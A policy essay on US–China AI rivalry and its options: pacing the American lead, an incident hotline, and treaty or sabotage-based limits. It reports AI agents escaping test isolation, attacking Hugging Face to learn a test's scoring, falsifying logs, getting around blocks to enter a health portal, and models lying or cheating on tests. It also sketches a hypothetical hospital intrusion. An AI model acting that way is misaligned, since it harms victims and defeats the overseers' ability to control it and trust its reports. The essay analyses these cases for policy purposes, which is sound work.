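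### How much time a lead can buy

Supporters of pacing see the American lead as time the United States can use to slow down, and a simple calculation shows how much time it provides. Suppose the two countries normally advance at the same rate and the United States is *L* months ahead. If it slows to a fraction *p* of its normal pace while China continues at full speed, China catches up after *L*/(1 − *p*) months. In that time the United States makes progress that would normally have taken *pL*/(1 − *p*) months. The difference is *L*, so however much the United States slows, it gains at most *L* extra months before China catches up. With a seven-month lead, American companies could work at half speed for 14 months and make seven months of normal progress, a delay of seven months.

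Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If China did not slow down too, a lead of six to eight months would be too short to allow that delay. The 12–24 month lead that Anthropic has set as a policy goal would be about enough.

If American companies released fewer new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save effort. They train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and they buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that the top American companies' sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months,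 and that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

On that basis, ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on AI-driven research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer safety tests before release might have almost no effect on it. The estimates are rough, and evidence about distillation is scarce. But if the estimates are approximately right, the United States could start slowing down now, without first widening its lead or reaching an agreement with China.

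Many safety measures would reduce the American lead much less than a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has a tenfold advantage in computing power, and that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would set it back by perhaps 1–2%. The United States therefore doesn't need a bigger lead before it adopts testing and reporting rules.

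The value of the extra months would depend on what researchers did with them. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act on their own or deceive anyone in significant ways. Today's models can, so researchers can study the faults directly. But he also says people still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models. Seven months is long enough to test a model thoroughly and repair known faults, but nobody has shown that it is long enough to solve the problem of understanding them.

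### Whether leaders spend the time on safety

The events of 2026 are discouraging. American companies were already months ahead when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Shultz therefore rejects Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" the risk of losing control of their systems. Shultz notes that OpenAI admitted in September to six more cases of concerning behaviour by its models.

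Competition among American companies helps explain this. OpenAI may be half a year ahead of DeepSeek, but it is not nearly that far ahead of Anthropic, so it would lose customers to an American rival if it slowed down alone. The national lead gives American companies time for safety work only if they slow down together. Amodei says some ways of doing that are legally difficult and need government support, but the president opposes slowing down.

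There is some evidence on the other side. The companies hold back their best models for months, which leaves time for testing, although capabilities can keep growing internally during that time. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but this is his own account.

Anthropic also argues that a close race makes everyone careless. It points out that as of 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These findings show weaker safeguards in China, but not that a larger lead makes the leader safer, since American companies may be more careful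 because of their customers, staff or the law.

The lead could also become a reason to postpone safety indefinitely. Qian warns that "get ahead first" may become a permanent argument against any attempt to regulate the speed of AI. The people in Washington could not tell her how large a lead would be sufficient, but they still wanted a larger one first. Anthropic does give a figure, 12–24 months, but it would mean more if the companies and the government also committed to specific slowdowns once the lead reached it.

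### Whether Beijing bargains only with a stronger rival

Anthropic holds that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large lead in capabilities. A Chinese government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept limits, because it can get better terms by waiting. McGuire's remark that China still believes it can catch up fits this reasoning.

The Cold War offers precedents for both sides of this debate. In 1983 the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks. They later returned, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated this class of weapons. Supporters of bargaining from strength can claim that as a success. But in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, Moscow rejected its plan for international control. The first agreements to cap the two countries'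 long-range missiles came only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

A weaker country may refuse limits because they would lock in its weakness. China's state media have already described pacing in those terms. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Global Times calling Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Beijing has been willing to talk while behind, but talking requires it to give up little, so its willingness doesn't show whether a larger American lead would make it accept or resist limits.

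### China's record on earlier promises

People who distrust an agreement with China often cite the cyber-espionage accord of September 2015. Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its own companies an advantage. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with acting in association with China's Ministry of State Security to hack technology companies and many others. The Justice Department said the hacking violated the 2015 promise.

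Technology transfer is a second case. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest. In 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese officials were still requiring this, often through informal pressure that left little written record. By this account, China formally kept its promise while continuing the practice it was meant to end.

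The evidence on the cyber accord is more mixed. FireEye, an American security firm, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, so American indictments and Xi's reorganisation of the military may explain it better. The accord also did not cover ordinary spying for national security, so many of the Chinese hacks that alarmed Americans, including thefts of government records, did not break it.

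China did, however, respond to a violation of the Montreal Protocol that outsiders could measure and Beijing had reason to correct. Under the treaty, China had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone. In 2018 scientists discovered that emissions were rising again, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities moved against illegal producers, and global emissions had already fallen sharply by 2019.

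Those who put the lead first can reply that a training run is much harder to detect than a gas in the atmosphere. They can also cite a September 2026 disclosure by Anthropic, reported by ChinaTalk, that Alibaba had used 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models to copy their skills, a practice known as distillation. But that dispute was with a company, and the Chinese government had not promised Washington anything about distillation.

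The record justifies distrusting Chinese promises that nobody can check, but not refusing every agreement. It is also a reason for the United States to keep some lead while making agreements. If China secretly broke a shared limit, a lead of several months would give the United States more time to notice and respond.

### Whether seeking dominance makes China more dangerous

An open American attempt to stay far ahead could lead China to try harder. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that spread widely in September 2026. Liu fears what AI will do to society and to his own job, but says he keeps building it because other companies would carry on without him. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His post drew sympathetic coverage in prominent Chinese media and strong support online. Liu's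 reasons suggest that American talk of dominance helps Chinese companies motivate their staff, though one engineer's reasons are not evidence of a state crash programme.

Anthropic replies that Beijing needed no provocation to invest in AI and chips. China launched its Made in China 2025 industrial strategy and its national chip fund years before the United States restricted chip exports, and has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors. A shortage of advanced chips also limits how much China could achieve with a crash effort.

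That reply is a weaker answer to the fear of sabotage. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics, a research group attached to the magazine Foreign Policy. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. There is no sign that Beijing has decided to do either. But the more successfully the United States prevents China from catching up, the more China stands to gain from slowing American companies instead. The tighter security that Amodei calls for at AI companies would make theft and tampering harder, but it would not protect TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan.

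## The case for limited cooperation between rivals

Advocates of limited cooperation want the United States and Chinese governments to work together only on dangers that could hurt both countries. They don't ask either country to share a model, give up a lead or slow down. Washington would want to hear about a runaway Chinese AI agent whether American companies were seven months ahead or seven months behind, so the case for a warning system does not depend on which country is ahead.

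Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that states have often cooperated with rivals over dangerous technology. Sometimes they did so because a risk crossed borders and neither side could manage it alone, and sometimes because both feared an unintended war. Another motive is intelligence. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would also learn about the United States, so each side will want to learn more than it reveals.

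Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that the two countries will cooperate much on AI. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), she says both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard to "take aggressive action together". Advocates of limited cooperation mostly accept this, so they propose small steps.

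Whether rivals cooperate also depends on the type of danger. In *超越二元论* (2025), Qi Haotian of Peking University classifies relations between countries over AI by how serious a risk is and how easily people can identify it. Qi adds that the parties often judge the same risk differently, which leaves one keener to cooperate than the other. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems does serious harm that engineers can recognise once they find it, so the two governments have something definite to discuss.

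### What should trigger a warning

Three American analysts gave VOA different views on what the incident channel should carry. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

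These tests would flag different events. If the Australian health portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June 2026 had been Chinese, the intrusion would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because it caused no known physical harm. Triolo's test gives earlier warning, since a break-in comes before the damage. It would also produce far more alerts, and officials who receive many trivial ones may stop reading them. Sisson's distinction is hard to apply at first, because the victim of an intrusion usually can't tell whether anyone ordered it.

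Triolo says both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and would then need technical staff to run the channel. He thinks the channel could remain useful during periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information shared through it.

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue around the channel. Participants would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information, set procedures for notification and review incidents afterwards. Company representatives and cybersecurity officials would join its subgroups, while existing defence links would handle military AI. The review is valuable because first reports are often wrong, and a government that never learns what happened may assume the worst next time.

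### Shared terms or a red line

Liu Chong wants the two countries to agree first on what they mean by AI risk. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security. His proposal appeared just after the September summit. 최 summarises it in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, an article for the Korean news agency Newspim.

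Liu argues that AI changes too fast to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous, so he prefers a response that scales with the risk. The United States and China would need common standards for how much autonomy makes an AI system dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. They would not have to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the same industrial policy. Liu wants this minimal cooperation to continue even if technological competition gets worse.

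A graded scheme might require a routine report when an agent escapes its test environment, an immediate call when it enters a foreign network, and contact between the leaders when its operator cannot stop it. However, a government can always argue that an incident belongs one level lower. A fixed threshold is harder to dispute but may soon be outdated.

Liu's own institution has not settled on one approach. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote after the summit that the two countries should draw red lines around high-risk behaviour and set up early warning and incident notification. Li's article on the Washington meeting presents these as practical ways to limit the race. *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* also suggests that the two sides rehearse extreme scenarios together. Rehearsals would show whether officials on each side understood the agreed terms alike,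 which a glossary alone cannot do. The two approaches are compatible, since a fixed line suits human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and a scale suits cyber incidents, where the facts arrive slowly.

Liu's proposal serves Chinese interests in one respect. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing AI risks because most of their best models are closed. Chinese companies have published little about their own safety tests, so disclosure would be lopsided. Liu does not speak for the government, but CICIR's ties to the security ministry make it more plausible that China's security agencies would tolerate such talks.

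### The Hugging Face intrusion

Much of this worry stems from a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with about 1,200 agents that it believed were isolated. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the agents also falsified logs to conceal their activity.

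The dates matter most for diplomacy. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. If the target had been a Chinese company that announced the attack on the same day, Beijing would have had evidence of a coordinated intrusion and forged records for four days before OpenAI reached that conclusion. A hotline would have been little use during that time, because OpenAI had not yet worked out that the intrusion was an accident and nobody in Washington could have explained it.

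Notification was slower still in the Australian case. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) reports that the agent was collecting medical data when security controls blocked it. It found another way into the portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed the intrusion in August and told Australia by email on 10 September, nearly three months after it happened. Australia is an American ally, but a Chinese ministry that received such an email might ask what else the company and the US government had known.

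### A hospital incident, step by step

Suppose an AI agent escapes from the environment where an American company is testing it. While looking for more computing power, the agent breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, in western China, and overloads the servers that hold patient records. Doctors postpone operations, and ambulances go to other hospitals.

The hospital would probably notice first, but it would see only failing computers. Chinese investigators would have to find the intruder, recognise that it was an AI agent, and trace it through rented servers, perhaps in a third country, to an American developer. The developer would have much better evidence if it logged what its agents did and someone read the logs.

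Next, each side has to report the incident at home. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious network incident, so Beijing could know within hours. Washington depends on the company to come forward. A firm with no duty to report might wait until it was certain, since an early admission could bring lawsuits and lose customers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a mature federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. That capacity would be of little use if no one reported the accident.

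Whichever government learns enough first would call the other. Technical staff should speak before politicians do, because they can compare network addresses and times. But a hospital may count as critical infrastructure, so under Sisson's approach the leaders would be told soon afterwards. CAISI, which already tests Chinese models, is a natural choice to run the American end. A possible Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers describe as a government-backed body with ambitions to take part in international safety work. But it is a network of research institutions, so it would need a ministry's support to take a hospital offline or answer for the state. CCTV News reports that Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said after the summit that he understood the channel was already running. Neither September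 text names the office that would answer.

The caller then has to decide what to disclose. The hospital needs to know when the agent got in, which addresses it used, which passwords it stole, and whether it is still running. The company can withhold the model's parameters, its training methods and the details of the test. Disclosing the software flaw that let the agent in is riskier. If nobody else knew about it, telling Beijing would let the hospital protect itself but also give Chinese intelligence a way into other systems with the same flaw. Washington could reduce that risk by alerting the software's maker at the same time, so that a fix reached everyone quickly.

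Beijing might still take the accident for an attack. The intrusion came from an American system, disabled a civilian service and, if the agent behaved like those in July, left false records. Washington would also call it an accident if it had ordered an attack. If American officials said in advance exactly when the agent would stop, Chinese technicians could check whether it did. A stop at the stated time would show that the Americans now controlled the agent, but not that they had never sent it, so a later review of the company's logs would still be necessary.

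Washington could misread Beijing just as easily. A Chinese request for logs might look like an attempt to learn how the American model works. If Chinese cyber forces broke into the company's servers to shut the agent down, officials who had not heard about the hospital would see an unprovoked attack on a leading AI company. AI can also cause a misreading. CCTV News, citing a CNN report from September, says a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. The US military was preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the intelligence report.

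The channel would face a further difficulty if the model were Chinese and the hospital American, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and anyone could be running the agent. The developer would have no logs and no way to stop the agent, and Beijing could truthfully say that it knew nothing. The channel works best for agents that a company runs on its own servers.

### Cold War precedents

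The Moscow–Washington hotline, an encrypted teletype link, entered service in August 1963. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft he was sending were going to investigate. They might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. An AI incident channel would also let one side explain an alarming event before the other reacts. That would be harder in a case like OpenAI's, where the company did not know what its agents had done, than it was for Johnson, who knew where his aircraft were going.

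A less famous agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, from September 1971, is closer to what the AI channel needs. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and the country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. For AI, Washington and Beijing have not yet combined a duty to warn with a duty to act.

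The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 shows how rivals can make their competition safer without reducing it. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing, harassing and occasionally colliding with each other. The agreement forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and it set up regular meetings for naval officers to review incidents. It did not limit how many ships either country could build or where they could sail. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the officers kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The rules worked partly because navies command their own ships and can usually see who has come too close. By contrast, governments do not run the AI agents that got loose in 2026, and the victims could not immediately tell whose they were.

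China has a poor record of answering in a crisis. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, US diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) describes the Chinese as inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. This scepticism makes some sense at sea and in the air, where safer encounters may encourage the stronger military to operate closer to China. But Beijing has good reason to take a call about a runaway American AI agent, because such a warning would not give the US military that encouragement.

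In the early 1960s the United States also helped the Soviet Union secure its nuclear weapons by sharing basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation. Drawing on Jeffrey Ding's account of this case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. China asked for similar help in the early 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon design.

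The United States and China could share simple AI safety measures without revealing how their own models work. For example, one country can advise the other to keep test agents off the open internet and to store their logs where the agents can't alter them. A monitoring system built around the inner workings of a particular model would be much harder to share.

### Whether safety cooperation leaks capability

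The most serious objection to closer cooperation is that safety research can make a rival's AI more powerful, because safety improvements are hard to separate from performance improvements. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its responses, is a safety technique that also makes models perform better. Cooperation might also expose national secrets or let a rival plant a hidden weakness in shared software.

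Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of technical work against these dangers:

| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Creates openings for sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
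| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols rank as the safest because they mostly record what both sides already know. They include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on whom to notify and what to report, so the incident channel and much of Liu's shared vocabulary fall into this category. The main dangers of verification are that an inspector may see more than intended or that a partner may build in a secret way to fake compliance.

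Evaluations are riskier because testers try to discover the most a model can do, and the techniques they use can also improve it. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly raised performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests for cyber or biological weapons skills also contain specialist knowledge and give anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster for safety research, could be diverted to other uses or tampered with.

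Some work within the risky areas is safer. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content reveals little about national security. Bucknall and colleagues also think that rivals could evaluate systems for monitoring and controlling AI without the same risks as evaluating the models directly. Such evaluations would be useful after the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents had evaded the isolation meant to contain them.

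The exchange of testing practices that Bessent said he expected could involve either protocols or evaluations. Officials would be discussing protocols if they compared when companies test a model and who may block its release. Exchanging the actual tests for hacking ability would mean sharing evaluations in one of the most sensitive fields. A sensible exchange would start with procedures and leave out the tests themselves.

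The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how much knowledge past projects leaked. They also leave out the benefits of cooperation, so a low-risk project may not be worth doing. Two of the researchers work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists, so it has an interest in showing that cooperation can be safe. Even so, the reasoning behind the ratings is easy to check, and it does not support every kind of cooperation.

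Critics of cooperation should also compare the information it could leak with what Chinese developers already learn through distillation. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident would add almost nothing to what those developers know, but sharing unpublished cyber tests could teach them something new.

### Unofficial exchanges

Scientists and former officials can explore ideas that governments are not ready to discuss, in meetings that diplomats call Track II dialogues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together leading researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. At a later meeting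 in Venice, they identified research on verification as a possible area for cooperation.

Other experts have been working on a common vocabulary for years. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and Brookings have run a dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) presents the Chinese participants' ideas for the official talks. According to the Chinese edition, the dialogue has had 14 rounds, and each side has published three reports on AI terms. Officials who took up Liu's proposal could therefore start from existing definitions. Another CISS article supports Sisson's idea of ranking AI risks, which is close to what a graded system of responses would require.

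Politicians have also taken part in such contacts. At the end of April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill with two prominent Chinese AI researchers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold official talks, though there is no evidence that the event influenced their decision.

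Expert advocacy has had a more visible effect in China. Carnegie Endowment researchers call the creation of CnAISDA a significant victory for a group of Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks from AI. They also think the government backed it mainly to gain a role in international discussions, while economic growth remained the government's immediate priority. People who attend safety dialogues tend to take the dangers seriously already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the two governments will accept. Participants can draft a definition of a serious incident, but only governments can require companies to report such incidents.

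## The case for binding limits on the most advanced AI

A warning that an AI system has escaped is useful only if somebody can still stop the system. Supporters of binding limits doubt that anyone could stop one far more capable than people, so they see an incident channel as a first step at best. They want the United States and China to agree beforehand to slow, cap or halt the work that could produce such a system.

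More than 50,000 people endorsed a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, according to AI Safety Newsletter. The letter called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people were unlikely to keep control of a system a thousand times smarter than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports.

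### Whether it matters who builds it first

The fullest version of the argument is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The paper starts from how developers make AI models. They train a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers still can't reliably stop their models from lying to users or cheating on tests, which should be much easier than controlling a superintelligence. If a superintelligence pursued its own goals and nobody could stop it, having an American company build it would not make Americans any safer.

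In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share this fear but propose a different remedy. They think a government afraid of losing the race may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, and that the AI systems themselves could win.

The more likely people are to lose control of the first superintelligence, the less it matters which country builds it. Let *p* be the chance that they lose control, whichever country builds it. Let *A* be what the United States gains if it builds the system and keeps control, and *B* what it loses if China does. Being first is then worth (1 − *p*)(*A* + *B*) to the United States. If loss of control is certain, being first is worth nothing. If *p* is 10%, a figure that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept for the chance of human extinction, being first keeps 90% of its value. A 10% chance of extinction is a strong reason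 not to race, but it doesn't show that it is unimportant which country wins.

The chance of failure may also differ between builders. Those who want to preserve the American lead can argue that a careful American company is less likely to lose control than a careless Chinese one. Even a small difference in risk matters a great deal when everyone could die. Scher and colleagues answer that caution cannot make up for the fact that no company or regulator knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning to make it reliably pursue the aims people intend.

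If one country held back alone, it would gain no more time than its lead over the others, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months for the United States. They think a pact between only the United States and China might gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. They therefore want the two countries to begin a worldwide agreement and make other countries respect it.

### Three designs

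Supporters of limits disagree about what should hold the two countries back. MIRI's team has drafted a treaty. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the means to control the speed of development. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, relies on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, whose "AI War" advertisement had appeared two months earlier.

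| | Scher and colleagues | *Pacing the Frontier* | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | Unspecified; the signers want Washington to support an international effort | No signatories; the great powers need only recognise that rivals can sabotage their projects |
| Restrictions | Large training runs, unmonitored groups of chips, and some research | None yet; the signers want tools to pace automated AI development | Attempts to gain a monopoly on power through AI |
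| Trigger | A breach of the limits, or credible evidence of work towards superintelligence | Unspecified | A rival's belief that a project threatens its survival |
| Penalty | Sanctions first, then sabotage, seizure of chips or military attack | Unspecified | Sabotage, rising if necessary to attacks on data centres |

### A ceiling on training

The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

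This ceiling is low. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a new model trained with that much compute would be illegal. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low ceiling to leave a margin for error.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, governments would also have to place every large group of AI chips in declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. "Large" means more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A developer with undeclared chips could reach the range that needs approval, but reaching the banned range would be impractical.

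Limits on chips would not work for long without limits on research. Better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and someone could train it in a week on 16 unmonitored chips. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a sevenfold saving by itself.

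The draft would therefore restrict research into better general training methods, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many sites. A technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars could continue.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues based the draft partly on the assumption that existing models could do little to advance AI research on their own. They warned that once models could do much of that research, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how companies trained them. By July 2026, however, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to *Pacing the Frontier*. If they are right, limits on training alone are no longer enough, and an agreement would have to cover more of the everyday use of AI.

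The halt could last for decades. Governments would lift it once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years and agreed on which methods worked. Scher and colleagues reject a short pause in which AI systems do the safety research themselves, because systems safe enough to use might be too weak to solve the problem, and any that could solve it might be impossible to trust.

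### How the draft treats violators

A government that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the accused would have to give within five days. If that didn't resolve the matter, the government could turn to an Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China. The council could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

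The draft also allows any member with credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the member would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to announce what would end the attack, and the other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it then worked towards superintelligence, others could still attack it.

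These rules would work better against smaller countries than against the United States and China, the two that matter most. The council decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the rules. The other would then have only its right to act alone. Enforcement between the two would therefore depend on much the same threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

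Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Campbell (2026) also describes a sweeping agreement to slow AI as unlikely in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, but suggests that narrower cooperation might be possible. The MIRI team therefore sketches a gradual route. The two countries would start with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, warn each other before large training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most dangerous systems. Limits on training would come only after these steps. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 covers part of one early step.

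### What the companies' employees want

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers by early August, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

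The signers fear that automated research could improve AI faster than people can understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are not asking for a slowdown yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) likewise describes the purpose as being able to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

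The letter's modest request helps explain why it has so many signers. The Decoder points out that the signers disagree among themselves, and some would not have signed a letter that set a training limit. But without a threshold, each signer can have a different point in mind for slowing down, and a company could support the letter for years without slowing down.

The letter still matters because it came from people whose employers would lose revenue in a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has long advocated moving fast, said after the attack that companies may have to pace development to give society time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The leading companies might also gain from coordinated pacing, which would ease pressure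 from rivals close behind them.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues expect treaties to fail unless they are backed by force. They argue that militaries want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing to develop them in secret.

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of sabotage could restrain both the United States and China. Suppose China saw an American project close to superintelligence. China would be in danger if the Americans lost control of it, and at their mercy if they didn't. Beijing would therefore have reason to wreck the project either way, and Washington would have the same reason to wreck a Chinese one. Once both governments understood this, neither would expect to finish such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual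 assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

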